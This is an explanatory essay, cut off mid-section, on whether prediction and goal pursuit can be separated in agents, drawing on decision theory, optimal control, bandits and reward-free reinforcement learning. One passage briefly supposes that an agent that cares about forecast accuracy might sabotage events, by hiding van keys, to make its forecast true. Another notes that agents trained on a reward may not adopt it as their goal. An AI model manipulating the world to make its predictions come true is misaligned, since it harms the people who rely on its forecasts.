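# Whether prediction and goal pursuit can be separated in a general agent

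## What it would mean to separate prediction from goal pursuit

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a delivery robot or a program that books flights. To act well, it has to predict what will happen, usually depending on what it does. It also has to pursue a goal, which means choosing actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A general agent does both across many tasks and surroundings. Researchers in control engineering, decision theory and neuroscience have long asked whether prediction and goal pursuit can be separated or are the same process. The question matters again in artificial intelligence, where engineers build systems that learn much of what they know by prediction and then give them tasks.

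Prediction and goal pursuit can at least go wrong separately. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a drone with a friendly goal and a bad map may set the pizza down in traffic. It seems possible to change either the map or the goal without affecting the other. It is unclear how far this holds once the drone has to learn its map, perhaps by flying.

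### The basic vocabulary

A courier has one parcel to deliver each morning and can go by road or by bridge. By road, the parcel arrives on time on 60% of days. The bridge is either permanently open, in which case the parcel always arrives on time, or permanently closed, in which case it never does, and the courier thinks the two are equally likely. The courier is uncertain about the bridge only because they don't know a fixed fact, which trying to cross once would settle. Experience won't remove the uncertainty about the road, because traffic is bad on some mornings and not on others.

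Zhu (2026) defines the usual terms in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the town. The agent may not see the environment's full state; the courier, for example, does not see whether the bridge is open. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (the parcel was on time, or late) and takes an *action* (road or bridge), and the next state depends on the present state and the action. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has seen so far. "Always take the road" is a policy, and so is any rule that depends on how earlier deliveries went. A *reward* is a number that measures how well things are going, such as one point for each parcel on time. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

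A *world model* is the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe. People use the term loosely, and Zhu finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions as well as predictions. A model that takes the action as an input can predict what the courier will encounter by road and by bridge. A model trained only on parcel arrivals, with no record of the route, averages over whatever routes the couriers took. It may forecast the town's deliveries very well and still be useless for choosing a route. A world model doesn't have to be a separate component and can be implicit in a policy. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that for a certain class of goal-reaching agents, the policy alone determines an approximate world model.

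The last term is the *training objective*, the quantity that a learning procedure adjusts a system to improve. For a world model, this is often the probability the model assigned to what then happened. For a policy, it may be reward, or the probability the policy assigns to the action an expert took. The training objective is a fact about the procedure, and what the resulting system aims at, if anything, is a separate question.

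### The factored design

Decision theory has a standard way of holding prediction and goals apart. The agent has beliefs, in the form of a probability function $P$, and preferences, in the form of a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome a number. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

For each action $a$, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome, $P(o \mid a)$, by how good that outcome is, $U(o)$, and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the largest total. Information about the world goes into $P$, likes and dislikes go into $U$, and the two are combined only when they are multiplied.

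The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of going for a stroll when it might rain. Without an umbrella, the stroll is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. With one, it is comfortable either way. Illustrative utilities for these three outcomes are 10, 0 and 8. If the chance of rain is 30%, the expected utility is 7 without the umbrella and 8 with it, so the walker takes it. If a new forecast lowers the chance to 10%, the expected utilities become 9 and 8, and the walker leaves the umbrella at home, even though their tastes haven't changed. The walker would also leave it at home if the forecast stayed at 30% but they minded getting wet less, so that the wet stroll had a utility of 6. The expected utilities would then be 8.8 and 8.

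Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the best-known foundation for this theory, made the separation by assigning probabilities and utilities to different things. Probabilities belong to *states*, which are features of the world outside the agent's control, and utilities belong to *outcomes*, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a function $f$ from states to outcomes, and its value is $\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i))$. The $P(o\mid a)$ above is then the total probability of the states in which $a$ leads to $o$. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts obey his axioms, exactly one $P$ fits them, together with a $u$ that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

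So in this design one can change $P$ without changing $U$, provided $U$ covers only what the agent cares about for its own sake. The walker wants to carry an umbrella only as a means to something else, so that wish disappears when the forecast improves. In the model of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent's utilities generally depend on its probabilities, except for an underlying "intrinsic" utility function. Some versions of the theory have no such function. *Probability is real and value is complex* draws attention to the Jeffrey-Bolker setting, in which an agent has an expected value for every event but no separate utility function.

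Even if an agent's design cleanly separates prediction from goal pursuit, an outside observer may not be able to find the split. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two philanthropists, April and Autumn, who used to give to a malaria charity. Both thought that research on AI alignment had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, for an expected 100,000 lives. April then comes to believe that the research has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still believes the chance is 0.001% but comes to value success as much as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now calculate an expected 1 billion lives and move their donations to alignment research. April has changed her $P$ and Autumn has changed her $U$, but an observer who sees only their donations can't tell who changed which.

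This seems right about the donations but too strong about behaviour in general. If April and Autumn could each choose between a fixed prize if the research works and a 1% lottery ticket for the same prize, April should bet on the research and Autumn should take the ticket. Savage's theorem relies on comparisons like this across a very large range of possible acts, and it assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Without assumptions of that kind, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal, as Levine notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also cautions that the $P$ and $U$ the theorem derives need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

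Even though $P$ and $U$ can trade off freely against each other in one decision, it matters to get each of them right, because there is a rule for updating $P$ on evidence and no comparable rule for updating a mixture of $P$ and $U$. A comment on the April and Autumn post gives the example of a founder who would rather believe in a 90% chance of making \$1 billion than in the true 10% chance of making \$9 billion. The expected profit is the same either way. Then the founder sees evidence that is twice as likely if the company is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The true probability rises from 10% to about 18%, which nearly doubles the expected profit, but the comforting probability rises only from 90% to about 95%, which barely changes it. To match the true expected profit, the founder would need to believe in a 164% chance of making \$1 billion.

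*Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (2026) describes a human version of the same failure. Someone who finds a possible future unbearable may judge it improbable or refuse to imagine it, and so be unprepared if it happens. The post recommends a world model that can run without interference from preferences. It presents this as personal observation, without rigorous proof, but the mechanism is the same as in the founder example, except that the motive is avoiding distress rather than making a profit.

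Many agents are not factored at all. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from the reward signal. *Orthogonality is expensive* explains that this saves computation, because the agent acts after one pass through a network instead of searching over plans, and it need not learn features of the environment that are irrelevant to its reward. But if the reward changes, a policy that was optimal for the old reward may do very badly on the new one.

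One test for goal pursuit is whether behaviour adapts when actions have different consequences. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two players of tic-tac-toe. One works out its moves from the rules by minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible, and the other looks them up in a table covering every position. They play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still optimal while the table loses to almost anyone. Psychologists draw a similar line between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowledge of what actions lead to, and habit, which a stimulus sets off more or less automatically. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a reinforcement-learning textbook to this effect. On either account, a record of good moves under one set of rules does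 not settle whether the player is pursuing a goal.

Not everyone thinks that goals should be utilities, either. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents the world as the agent wants it to be. Levine describes a similar, established tradition in theoretical neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution over observations and the agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. Anyone who takes this view will find the distinction between $P$ and $U$ less natural than decision theorists do.

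### Three questions in the word "simultaneously"

The claim that a general agent must predict and pursue goals simultaneously could be about time, the training objective or the processes inside the agent. Settling it in one of these senses does not settle it in the others.

Taken as a claim about time, it is that the agent must go on learning while it acts. Engineers often avoid this. In *system identification* they record how a machine responds to various inputs, fit a model to the records, and only then design a controller. If the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus noise,

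$$s_{t+1}=A\,s_t+B\,a_t+w_t,$$

they can estimate the matrices $A$ and $B$ by least squares and then act as if the estimates were true, which goes by the name of *certainty equivalence*. Learning is over before acting begins. The courier has a harder time of it, with no records of the bridge and no way to get any except by going there.

The training objective raises a different issue, which is whether one loss (a measure of error that training pushes down) can produce both the world model and the policy. It can. Write $h$ for the agent's history, $a$ for its next action and $o'$ for the observation that follows. Zhu starts from the chain rule of probability, leaving the task implicit here:

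$$p(o',a\mid h)=\pi(a\mid h)\;p(o'\mid h,a)$$

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a system that learns to predict recorded sequences of actions and observations, much as a language model learns to predict text, improves at both under a single loss. The system can train on old recordings before it has ever acted, so a shared objective does not require learning and acting to overlap in time. However, the system learns the policy of whoever made the recordings. The loss contains no reward, and it is reasonable to doubt that imitation alone amounts to goal pursuit.

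As for process, the issue is whether predicting and choosing are distinct operations in the agent as it runs. The textbook case in which they are is a linear system with Gaussian noise, quadratic costs and a state that the controller cannot see directly. By the *separation principle*, the best controller consists of a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate $\hat s_t$ of the hidden state, and a rule $a_t=-K_t\hat s_t$, where $K_t$ is the same matrix that would be best if the state were visible. An engineer can design the filter without knowing the costs, and can compute $K_t$ without knowing how noisy the sensors are. Yet both halves run at every step, so estimation and action overlap in time while remaining separate in process. (The filter learns only the hidden state. The dynamics are known from the start.)

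Fast-WAM, a robot-control model that Zhu discusses, is nearly the reverse. It trains jointly on future video frames and actions, but at run time it produces actions without generating any frames. It performs competitively with systems that generate both. Prediction shaped the network during training, and the lack of an explicit prediction step at run time doesn't settle whether the network still does something internally that deserves to be called prediction.

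The separation is more complicated for people, because a person may be predicting her own next action. Hieronymi (2026) observes in *Prediction and Decision* that philosophers mostly discuss unhappy cases such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. She focuses on happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The expected-utility formula avoids the problem for a single choice because it uses the probability of an outcome given an action, not the probability of the action. An agent that plans several steps ahead can't avoid the problem as easily, because the outcome of its plan depends partly on its own later choices.

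### Training to predict and wanting to be right

The word "objective" can also blur the difference between a system trained to predict accurately and an agent that wants its predictions to be accurate. Training adjusts the system until its predictions are accurate. If an agent wants accuracy, its $U$ depends on accuracy, and it will choose actions to make its predictions accurate. Suppose a program forecasts each morning whether the courier's parcel will be late. Training can improve the forecasts. An agent that made the same forecasts and cared about being right could also make a forecast of a late delivery come true by hiding the keys to the van.

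The same gap exists for reward. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially where its surroundings differ from those in training. Conversely, a system's output can show goals that the system does not hold. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, which considers predictors as parts of AI systems that accept correction, notes that a predictor can output goal-directed behaviour simply because the thing it is predicting contains an agent with a goal. Given the first half of a chess game between masters, such a system may well continue with moves that work towards checkmate, though it would continue a game between beginners with blunders. Whether training for accuracy could eventually produce a system that wants accuracy is a separate, disputed question.

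## Learning and acting at the same time

Whether an agent can learn all about its world before acting depends largely on whether its actions change what it can learn. In one class of control problems they don't, and prediction and goal pursuit can be separated exactly.

### Where the separation is exact

Suppose a drone has to hover above a doorstep in gusty wind, using a noisy position sensor. To keep the algebra short, let its state $s_t$ be a single number, its distance to one side of the doorstep. The state and the sensor reading follow

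$$s_{t+1}=A s_t+B a_t+w_t,\qquad o_t=C s_t+v_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the wind and $v_t$ the sensor noise, both Gaussian. Each step costs $Qs_t^2+Ra_t^2$, so it is expensive to be off target and expensive to push hard. The designer knows all the constants and how large the noise tends to be.

By the separation principle, the best controller applies $a_t=-K_t\hat s_t$, where the estimate $\hat s_t$ comes from a Kalman filter. The gain $K_t$ comes from a Riccati equation, a recursion that starts at the last step and works backwards using $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. The filter corrects its estimate after each reading by a second gain $L_t$:

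$$\hat s_{t+1}=A\hat s_t+Ba_t+L_t(o_t-C\hat s_t)$$

In this version the controller picks $a_t$ just before it reads $o_t$. The gain $L_t$ comes from another Riccati equation, solved forwards from the first step using $A$, $C$ and the noise variances.

It isn't obvious that this should be optimal. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that minimising the error of an estimate and minimising the cost of control are different problems, so the substitution of $\hat s_t$ for $s_t$ needs its own argument. The argument starts from the estimation error $e_t=s_t-\hat s_t$. Subtracting the filter's equation from the drone's gives

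$$e_{t+1}=(A-L_tC)\,e_t+w_t-L_tv_t.$$

The term $Ba_t$ cancels because it appears in both equations. If the drone pushes itself a metre to the left, its true and estimated positions both move a metre left, so the push doesn't affect the gap between them.

The rest is bookkeeping. Completing the square turns the expected total cost into a constant plus a sum of terms $M_t\,\mathbb{E}[(a_t+K_ts_t)^2]$, with each $M_t$ positive. Putting $\hat s_t+e_t$ in place of $s_t$ splits the expectation into

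$$\mathbb{E}[(a_t+K_t\hat s_t)^2]+K_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[e_t^2],$$

because the error averages zero given everything the controller has observed, which removes the cross term. The actions cannot affect the second part, and choosing $a_t=-K_t\hat s_t$ makes the first part zero. The drone gains nothing by moving in order to see better, since no movement would make it see better.

Early work on continuous-time systems often assumed without proof that the size of the estimation error does not depend on the control, a mistake Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) describe in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*. The assumption needs proof because a nonlinear controller makes the sensor readings non-Gaussian, and it might then get extra information from them. The usual discrete-time version, like the one above, doesn't have this difficulty. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the separation principle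 for controllers whose feedback loop has a unique solution for every possible course of the noise, and they allow noise with sudden jumps.

Gaussian noise therefore matters less than one might expect. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves that the principle also holds when the initial state is not Gaussian, and attributes this to the linear dynamics, linear observations and quadratic cost. Linear observations are necessary. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) shows that the separation fails when a sensor's reading depends on a product of the action and the state, because the estimation error then depends on the control. Similarly, a drone whose camera works better near the ground would have a reason to descend regardless of where it is meant to hover.

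### Two controllers with different information

The separation can also fail when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample with two controllers and two steps. The first controller observes the state exactly and can shift it, at a cost of $k^2$ times the square of the shift. The second observes the shifted state through noise and tries to cancel it. Its action has no cost, but the square of whatever remains is added to the total.

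The first controller can do better by shifting the state to the nearest point on a widely spaced grid than by shrinking it a little. The second controller knows the grid, so it can identify the point despite the noise and cancel the state completely. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) analyses a version with bounded noise, in which the costs are easy to check. Suppose the noise is uniform with variance 1, so that its magnitude never exceeds $\sqrt3$, the initial state has a standard deviation of 10, and $k=0.1$. A grid with points $2\sqrt3$ apart then costs at most $k^2\times 3=0.03$. If the first controller does nothing and the second uses the best linear estimate, the cost is $100/101$, or about 0.99. If the first controller cancels the state by itself, the cost is 1. No other pair of linear rules does noticeably better than 0.99, and the grid's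 advantage grows without limit as $k$ shrinks and the initial spread grows in proportion.

Here, designing the estimator requires knowing the goal. The best estimate of the state from a reading of 3.1 depends on whether the first controller moves the state onto a grid or leaves it alone, and the goal determines which it should do.

The control theorist John Doyle questioned whether the example matters in practice, because engineers can often install a separate channel between controllers, and linear control is optimal again if that channel is perfect. Grover and Sahai reply that real channels have finite capacity, and that with any such channel the best nonlinear strategies can still beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. That seems a fair answer, though the effect is not universal. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) solve the problem numerically in *General Decentralized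 Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* and confirm that linear or affine strategies are optimal for some parameters and worse than nonlinear ones for others.

A single agent has this problem only if it forgets things, since an agent with a perfect memory still knows whatever it knew earlier. Someone who leaves a note on the fridge, for example, is acting partly so that they can predict better tomorrow.

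### Unknown parameters and dual control

The drone's designer knew the constant $B$, which determines how far a given push moves the drone. If nobody has weighed the parcel, $B$ is uncertain and the filter can no longer subtract the effect of each push exactly. A hard push reveals more about $B$ than a gentle one, so the agent's actions now affect how much it learns.

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this situation in 1960. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts his observation that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards the objective and disturb it to find out how it responds, so that later control improves. He called this *dual control*. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) identifies it with what people now call the trade-off between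 exploration and exploitation, where *exploration* is acting in order to learn, which makes the immediate result somewhat worse.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study about the simplest example there is. The agent chooses an input $a$ and observes $a\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $\theta$ is unknown. If $\theta$ is a single number and the agent's uncertainty about it has variance $P$, then after one observation the variance is

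$$P'=P-\frac{P^2a^2}{\sigma^2+a^2P}=\frac{P\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+a^2P}.$$

With $P$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The input that works best immediately may well be small, in which case it need not be the best in the long run.

Later theorists asked when probing is worthless. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise*, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse answered this by defining a control as having no dual effect if the agent's remaining uncertainty does not depend on its past actions. The hovering drone with known constants meets this definition, so it can treat its estimate as the truth.

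When there is a dual effect, the exact solution is usually too hard to compute, because the agent has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as future states, and there are far more possible beliefs than states. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general. Wang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists in their problem and that standard iterative methods converge to the optimal cost, even when inputs and costs are unbounded. To do so, they replace the Gaussian noise with noise that takes countably many values, and they leave open how close the resulting problem is to the original.

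Predicting and choosing can still be separate processes. The agent can keep a probability distribution over everything it doesn't know, including $B$ or $\theta$, update it by Bayes' rule, and choose each action based on that distribution. The updating requires no knowledge of the goal. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) presents the separation principle in this broader form, in which the estimate is the whole distribution, and argues that the principle depends mainly on what information the controller has when it decides. Feldbaum's problem therefore leaves the two processes distinct, but it rules out a chooser that ignores how its actions will change its beliefs. Witsenhausen's problem is a stronger challenge to separation, because there the correct way to update depends on the other controller's policy.

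### The courier over N days

The courier, choosing each morning between the road and the untried bridge, has exactly this kind of problem.

If the job lasts one day, the road is better, with an expected 0.6 parcels on time against 0.5. Over $N$ days, always taking the road yields $0.6N$. Suppose instead that the courier tries the bridge on the first day. If it is open, they use it from then on and deliver every parcel on time. If it is closed, they go back to the road. Each later day is then worth $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.6=0.8$ on average, so the total is

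$$0.5+0.8\,(N-1).$$

Trying the bridge delivers 0.1 fewer expected parcels on the first day and 0.2 more on each day after it. The expected total is already higher when $N=2$, at 1.3 parcels against 1.2, and over ten days it is 7.7 against 6.0. If the courier is going to try the bridge at all, they should do it at once, because each day of delay loses 0.2 expected parcels. Over ten days, the trial is worthwhile as long as the chance that the bridge is open exceeds about 13%.

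A certainty-equivalent courier compares 60% for the road with 50% for the bridge and takes the road. They get no information about the bridge from that trip, so their estimates and their choice are the same the next morning, and they never learn, however long the job lasts. The courier's mistake is to treat an uncertainty that one trip could remove as if it were ordinary chance. The fault is not in their goal or in their world model, which is as accurate as the evidence allows.

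### The price of learning first

The courier needs only one crossing to answer their question for good, so they can learn on the first day and act after that without losing anything by separating the two. Most experience is noisier, so it is harder to know when to stop learning.

The standard model of learning while acting is the two-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent chooses one of two options, and each option gives a random reward with an unknown average. The agent's *regret* is the reward it loses by not always choosing the better option. The gap between the two averages is $\Delta$.

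The simplest way to learn first is to try each option $n$ times and then commit to the one that did better. If the gap between their average rewards is around 1, trying the worse option $n$ times loses about $n$ in reward. If the gap is around $1/\sqrt n$, the agent still has a substantial chance of committing to the worse option, and losing $1/\sqrt n$ in every remaining round adds up to about $T/\sqrt n$ over $T$ rounds. Increasing $n$ raises the first loss and lowers the second. They balance when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, so the worst-case regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Strategies that keep mixing exploration with exploitation hold it to order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds is 10,000 for learning first and 1,000 for mixing.

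Learning first adds less regret than this suggests, because the problem is mainly having to fix the length of the trial in advance. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, also analyse agents that alternate between the options until the difference is clear enough and then commit to one. These agents don't need to know the gap $\Delta$ in advance, and their regret is at most $32\sqrt T+2\Delta$, which is again of order $\sqrt T$.

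A smaller penalty remains. For a fixed gap and a very long run, the best achievable regret is a constant times $\log T/\Delta$, and Garivier and colleagues prove what the constant is for each kind of strategy:

| | Fixed trial, then commit | Trial until clear, then commit | Explore and exploit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known in advance | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | no workable trial length | 4 | 2 |

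In both rows, an agent that commits after a trial of flexible length has twice the regret of one that never commits. When the gap is unknown, this is because the agent that commits has to compare two averages, each based on $n$ trials. With rewards of variance 1, the difference between them has variance $2/n$. An agent that doesn't commit keeps choosing whichever option looks better. If that option really is better, choosing it adds no regret, and the rewards it collects eventually give the agent a nearly exact estimate of that option's average. The difference between the averages then has variance of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials of the worse option, so the agent needs half as many of those trials for the same precision.

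There are several reasons not to overstate the factor of two. The proof assumes that the agent samples both options equally before it commits. Garivier and colleagues acknowledge that the claim would be empty without some such restriction, because an agent could use the best mixed strategy as its "trial" and never end it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the bounds and keeps the restriction for the same reason. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) shows that exploring and committing twice is enough to match the best strategies in the long run, so the agent doesn't have to mix the two activities at every step. The penalty can also be smaller with more than two options. If one option is better than a hundred others that are all equally bad, Garivier and colleagues' bound for a committing strategy is only 10% above the optimum.

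In their simulations with a gap of 0.2, the strategy that commits without knowing the gap does very well over short horizons. The others start to beat it only when $T\Delta^2$ is much larger than 10, which here means well over 250 rounds. A company that tests two versions of a website for a week and then keeps the winner probably isn't losing much.

### Certainty equivalence with added noise

The certainty-equivalent courier never learned because their actions revealed nothing about the bridge. One crude remedy is to act on the best estimate but occasionally act at random, and in linear-quadratic control no method can do better.

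Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, consider an agent that sees its state exactly but doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$ of its linear dynamics. Each time the length of the run doubles, the agent re-estimates them by least squares. It acts as if its estimates were correct (certainty equivalence), but adds random noise to each action. With $d_x$ state dimensions and $d_u$ action dimensions, its regret over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{d_u^2d_xT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The proof rules out regret of order $\log T$, which other researchers had conjectured might be possible.

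The noise is essential because the agent has to depart from its control rule to find out which system it is in. Suppose it runs $a_t=-0.5\,s_t$ in a system where $A=1$ and $B=1$. Then the state follows $s_{t+1}=0.5\,s_t+w_t$. If instead $A=1.1$ and $B=1.2$, the state follows the same equation, since $1.1-1.2\times0.5=0.5$. The agent cannot distinguish the two systems however much data it collects under this rule, although they call for different controllers.

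A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt T$ comes from. Noise of variance $\nu^2$ adds about $\nu^2$ to the loss at each step, or $\nu^2T$ in all, and reduces the squared error in the estimates to about $1/(\nu^2T)$. Simchowitz and Foster prove that using a controller built on slightly wrong estimates adds a loss per step at most proportional to the squared error, so over $T$ steps the errors add about $1/\nu^2$. The total added loss, $\nu^2T+1/\nu^2$, is smallest when $\nu^2=1/\sqrt T$, where it equals $2\sqrt T$.

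This is strong evidence that prediction and goal pursuit are fairly loosely connected. The estimator is plain least squares and does not use the cost function. The controller treats the estimates as exact. The agent still has to learn while it acts, and the noise worsens its performance, but no part of it calculates the value of information. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* instead proposes a bonus that directs exploration towards what is uncertain, without making the controller much harder to compute.

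The result does not carry over to agents in general. In the linear system, every random push reveals something about $B$, and small errors in the model do little harm. In other environments, an agent may have to make a long series of correct choices before it sees anything informative. With twenty binary choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random will get through about once in a million attempts. Simchowitz and Foster note that for problems with discrete states, the time needed for random exploration can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

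### Learning a model before the goal is known

The most ambitious way to separate prediction from goal pursuit would be to learn the model before anyone specifies a goal. The bandit results don't show whether this is possible, because all exploration in a bandit problem concerns one particular reward.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into two phases. In the first, the agent explores an unknown environment in episodes of $H$ steps and receives no reward. In the second, it receives an arbitrary reward function and must produce a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, using only the data it has already collected. The measure of difficulty is the number of episodes the agent needs in the first phase.

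For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data by running policies drawn at random from the resulting set, and uses the data to estimate the probability of every transition. Once the real reward is given, it uses these estimates to plan. The agent can safely know little about states that are almost impossible to reach, because no policy's reward depends much on them.

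With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes grows as $S^2A/\epsilon^2$, times a power of $H$ and logarithmic factors. With a reward known from the start, it grows as $SA/\epsilon^2$. Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about $S$. Roughly, an agent with one goal needs only a single number for each state and action, the average value of the next state, while an agent that must be ready for any goal needs the probability of each of the $S$ possible next states. The second agent can then use the same model for every later goal without further data.

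*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) has since tightened these bounds. It proves that when the dynamics can differ from step to step, the extra factor of $S$ is unavoidable for reward-free methods. Any such method needs on the order of $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best existing algorithm up to logarithmic factors. But if the reward will come from a fixed class of moderate size, the paper gives an algorithm that removes the extra factor of $S$ and needs only about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes for small $\epsilon$.

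Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study an intermediate case, in which the agent knows in advance $M$ goals that it may have to pursue. They give an algorithm that prepares it for all of them using an amount of experience that scales as $SAH^3\log M/\epsilon^2$, again up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound in which the extra factor is $\log M$ or $S$, whichever is smaller. In an environment with 1,000 states, then, preparing for a million possible goals takes about 14 times as much experience as preparing for one, while preparing for every conceivable goal takes about 1,000 times as much. Even a vague idea of what the goal will be therefore removes most of the extra experience needed.

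A factor of $S$ would still be prohibitive in an environment with too many states to list. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the penalty for not knowing the reward disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where the transitions and rewards are linear functions of a limited number of known features. Few real environments come with such features, so it is unclear how much this result helps in practice.

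All of these results are measured in episodes, not in the reward lost during them. That suits a robot that can practise in a simulator overnight, but not the courier, whose customers are waiting for their parcels on the day of the trip to the bridge. The agent in Jin and colleagues' scheme learns its model without knowing what the model is for, but it gets its data by pursuing a long list of makeshift goals, one for each state and step, rather than by watching passively.

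## Whether pursuing goals requires a predictive model

An agent that learns how its world works before anyone gives it a goal has a world model, but it is less obvious that every successful agent needs one. *General agents contain world models* recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that agents can behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense. A courier with a good enough list of instructions ("if the road is jammed, turn left at the church") might never have to predict anything. Several theorems seem to show that successful agents do need a model, but their definitions of a model differ considerably.

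### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome steady in spite of disturbances, such as the part of a cow's brain that controls its temperature. The system has a state $S$, drawn from fixed probabilities. The regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Regulation is as good as possible when the entropy of the outcome,

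$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

is as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes chooses its action as a function of the system's state, $R=h(S)$. They call this regulator a model of the system because $h$ maps each state of the system to one of the regulator's actions.

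The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest, but it doesn't have to. A thermostat with two identical switches for one heater could pick between them at random and regulate just as well. Conant and Ashby accept this, and conclude that optimal regulators that are not models are unnecessarily complex.

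*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* defends this as neat mathematics but leaves aside what counts as a model, which is the main difficulty. The function $h$ need not predict anything, because the regulator responds to a state that is already given. It can even be constant, as *General agents contain world models* objects, citing Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. If a greenhouse needs its heater on all winter, a switch fixed in the "on" position is a "model" of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a courier who never delivers any parcels produces an outcome with zero entropy.

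According to a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez doubts that the 1970 paper proves what it set out to prove. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks without an apparent model. Virgo and colleagues take this as a sign that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting, and they offer a different theorem in the same spirit.

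### Doing well when the world changes

The taped switch works only because neither its task nor its surroundings ever change. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which is a model of what affects what.

Suppose a sensor turns on a warning light whenever there is ice on the bridge. While the sensor works, the courier only has to know that the light and the ice occur together. If somebody cuts the power to the light, a courier who doesn't know that the ice controls the light may think the bridge is safe because the light is off. To do well after every change that might occur, the courier has to know the direction of cause and effect.

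*General agents contain world models* shows that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent can plan for any goal using the joint probabilities of ice and light, even though those probabilities generally don't reveal which causes which. The paper then examines how much an agent must know if only its goals vary.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

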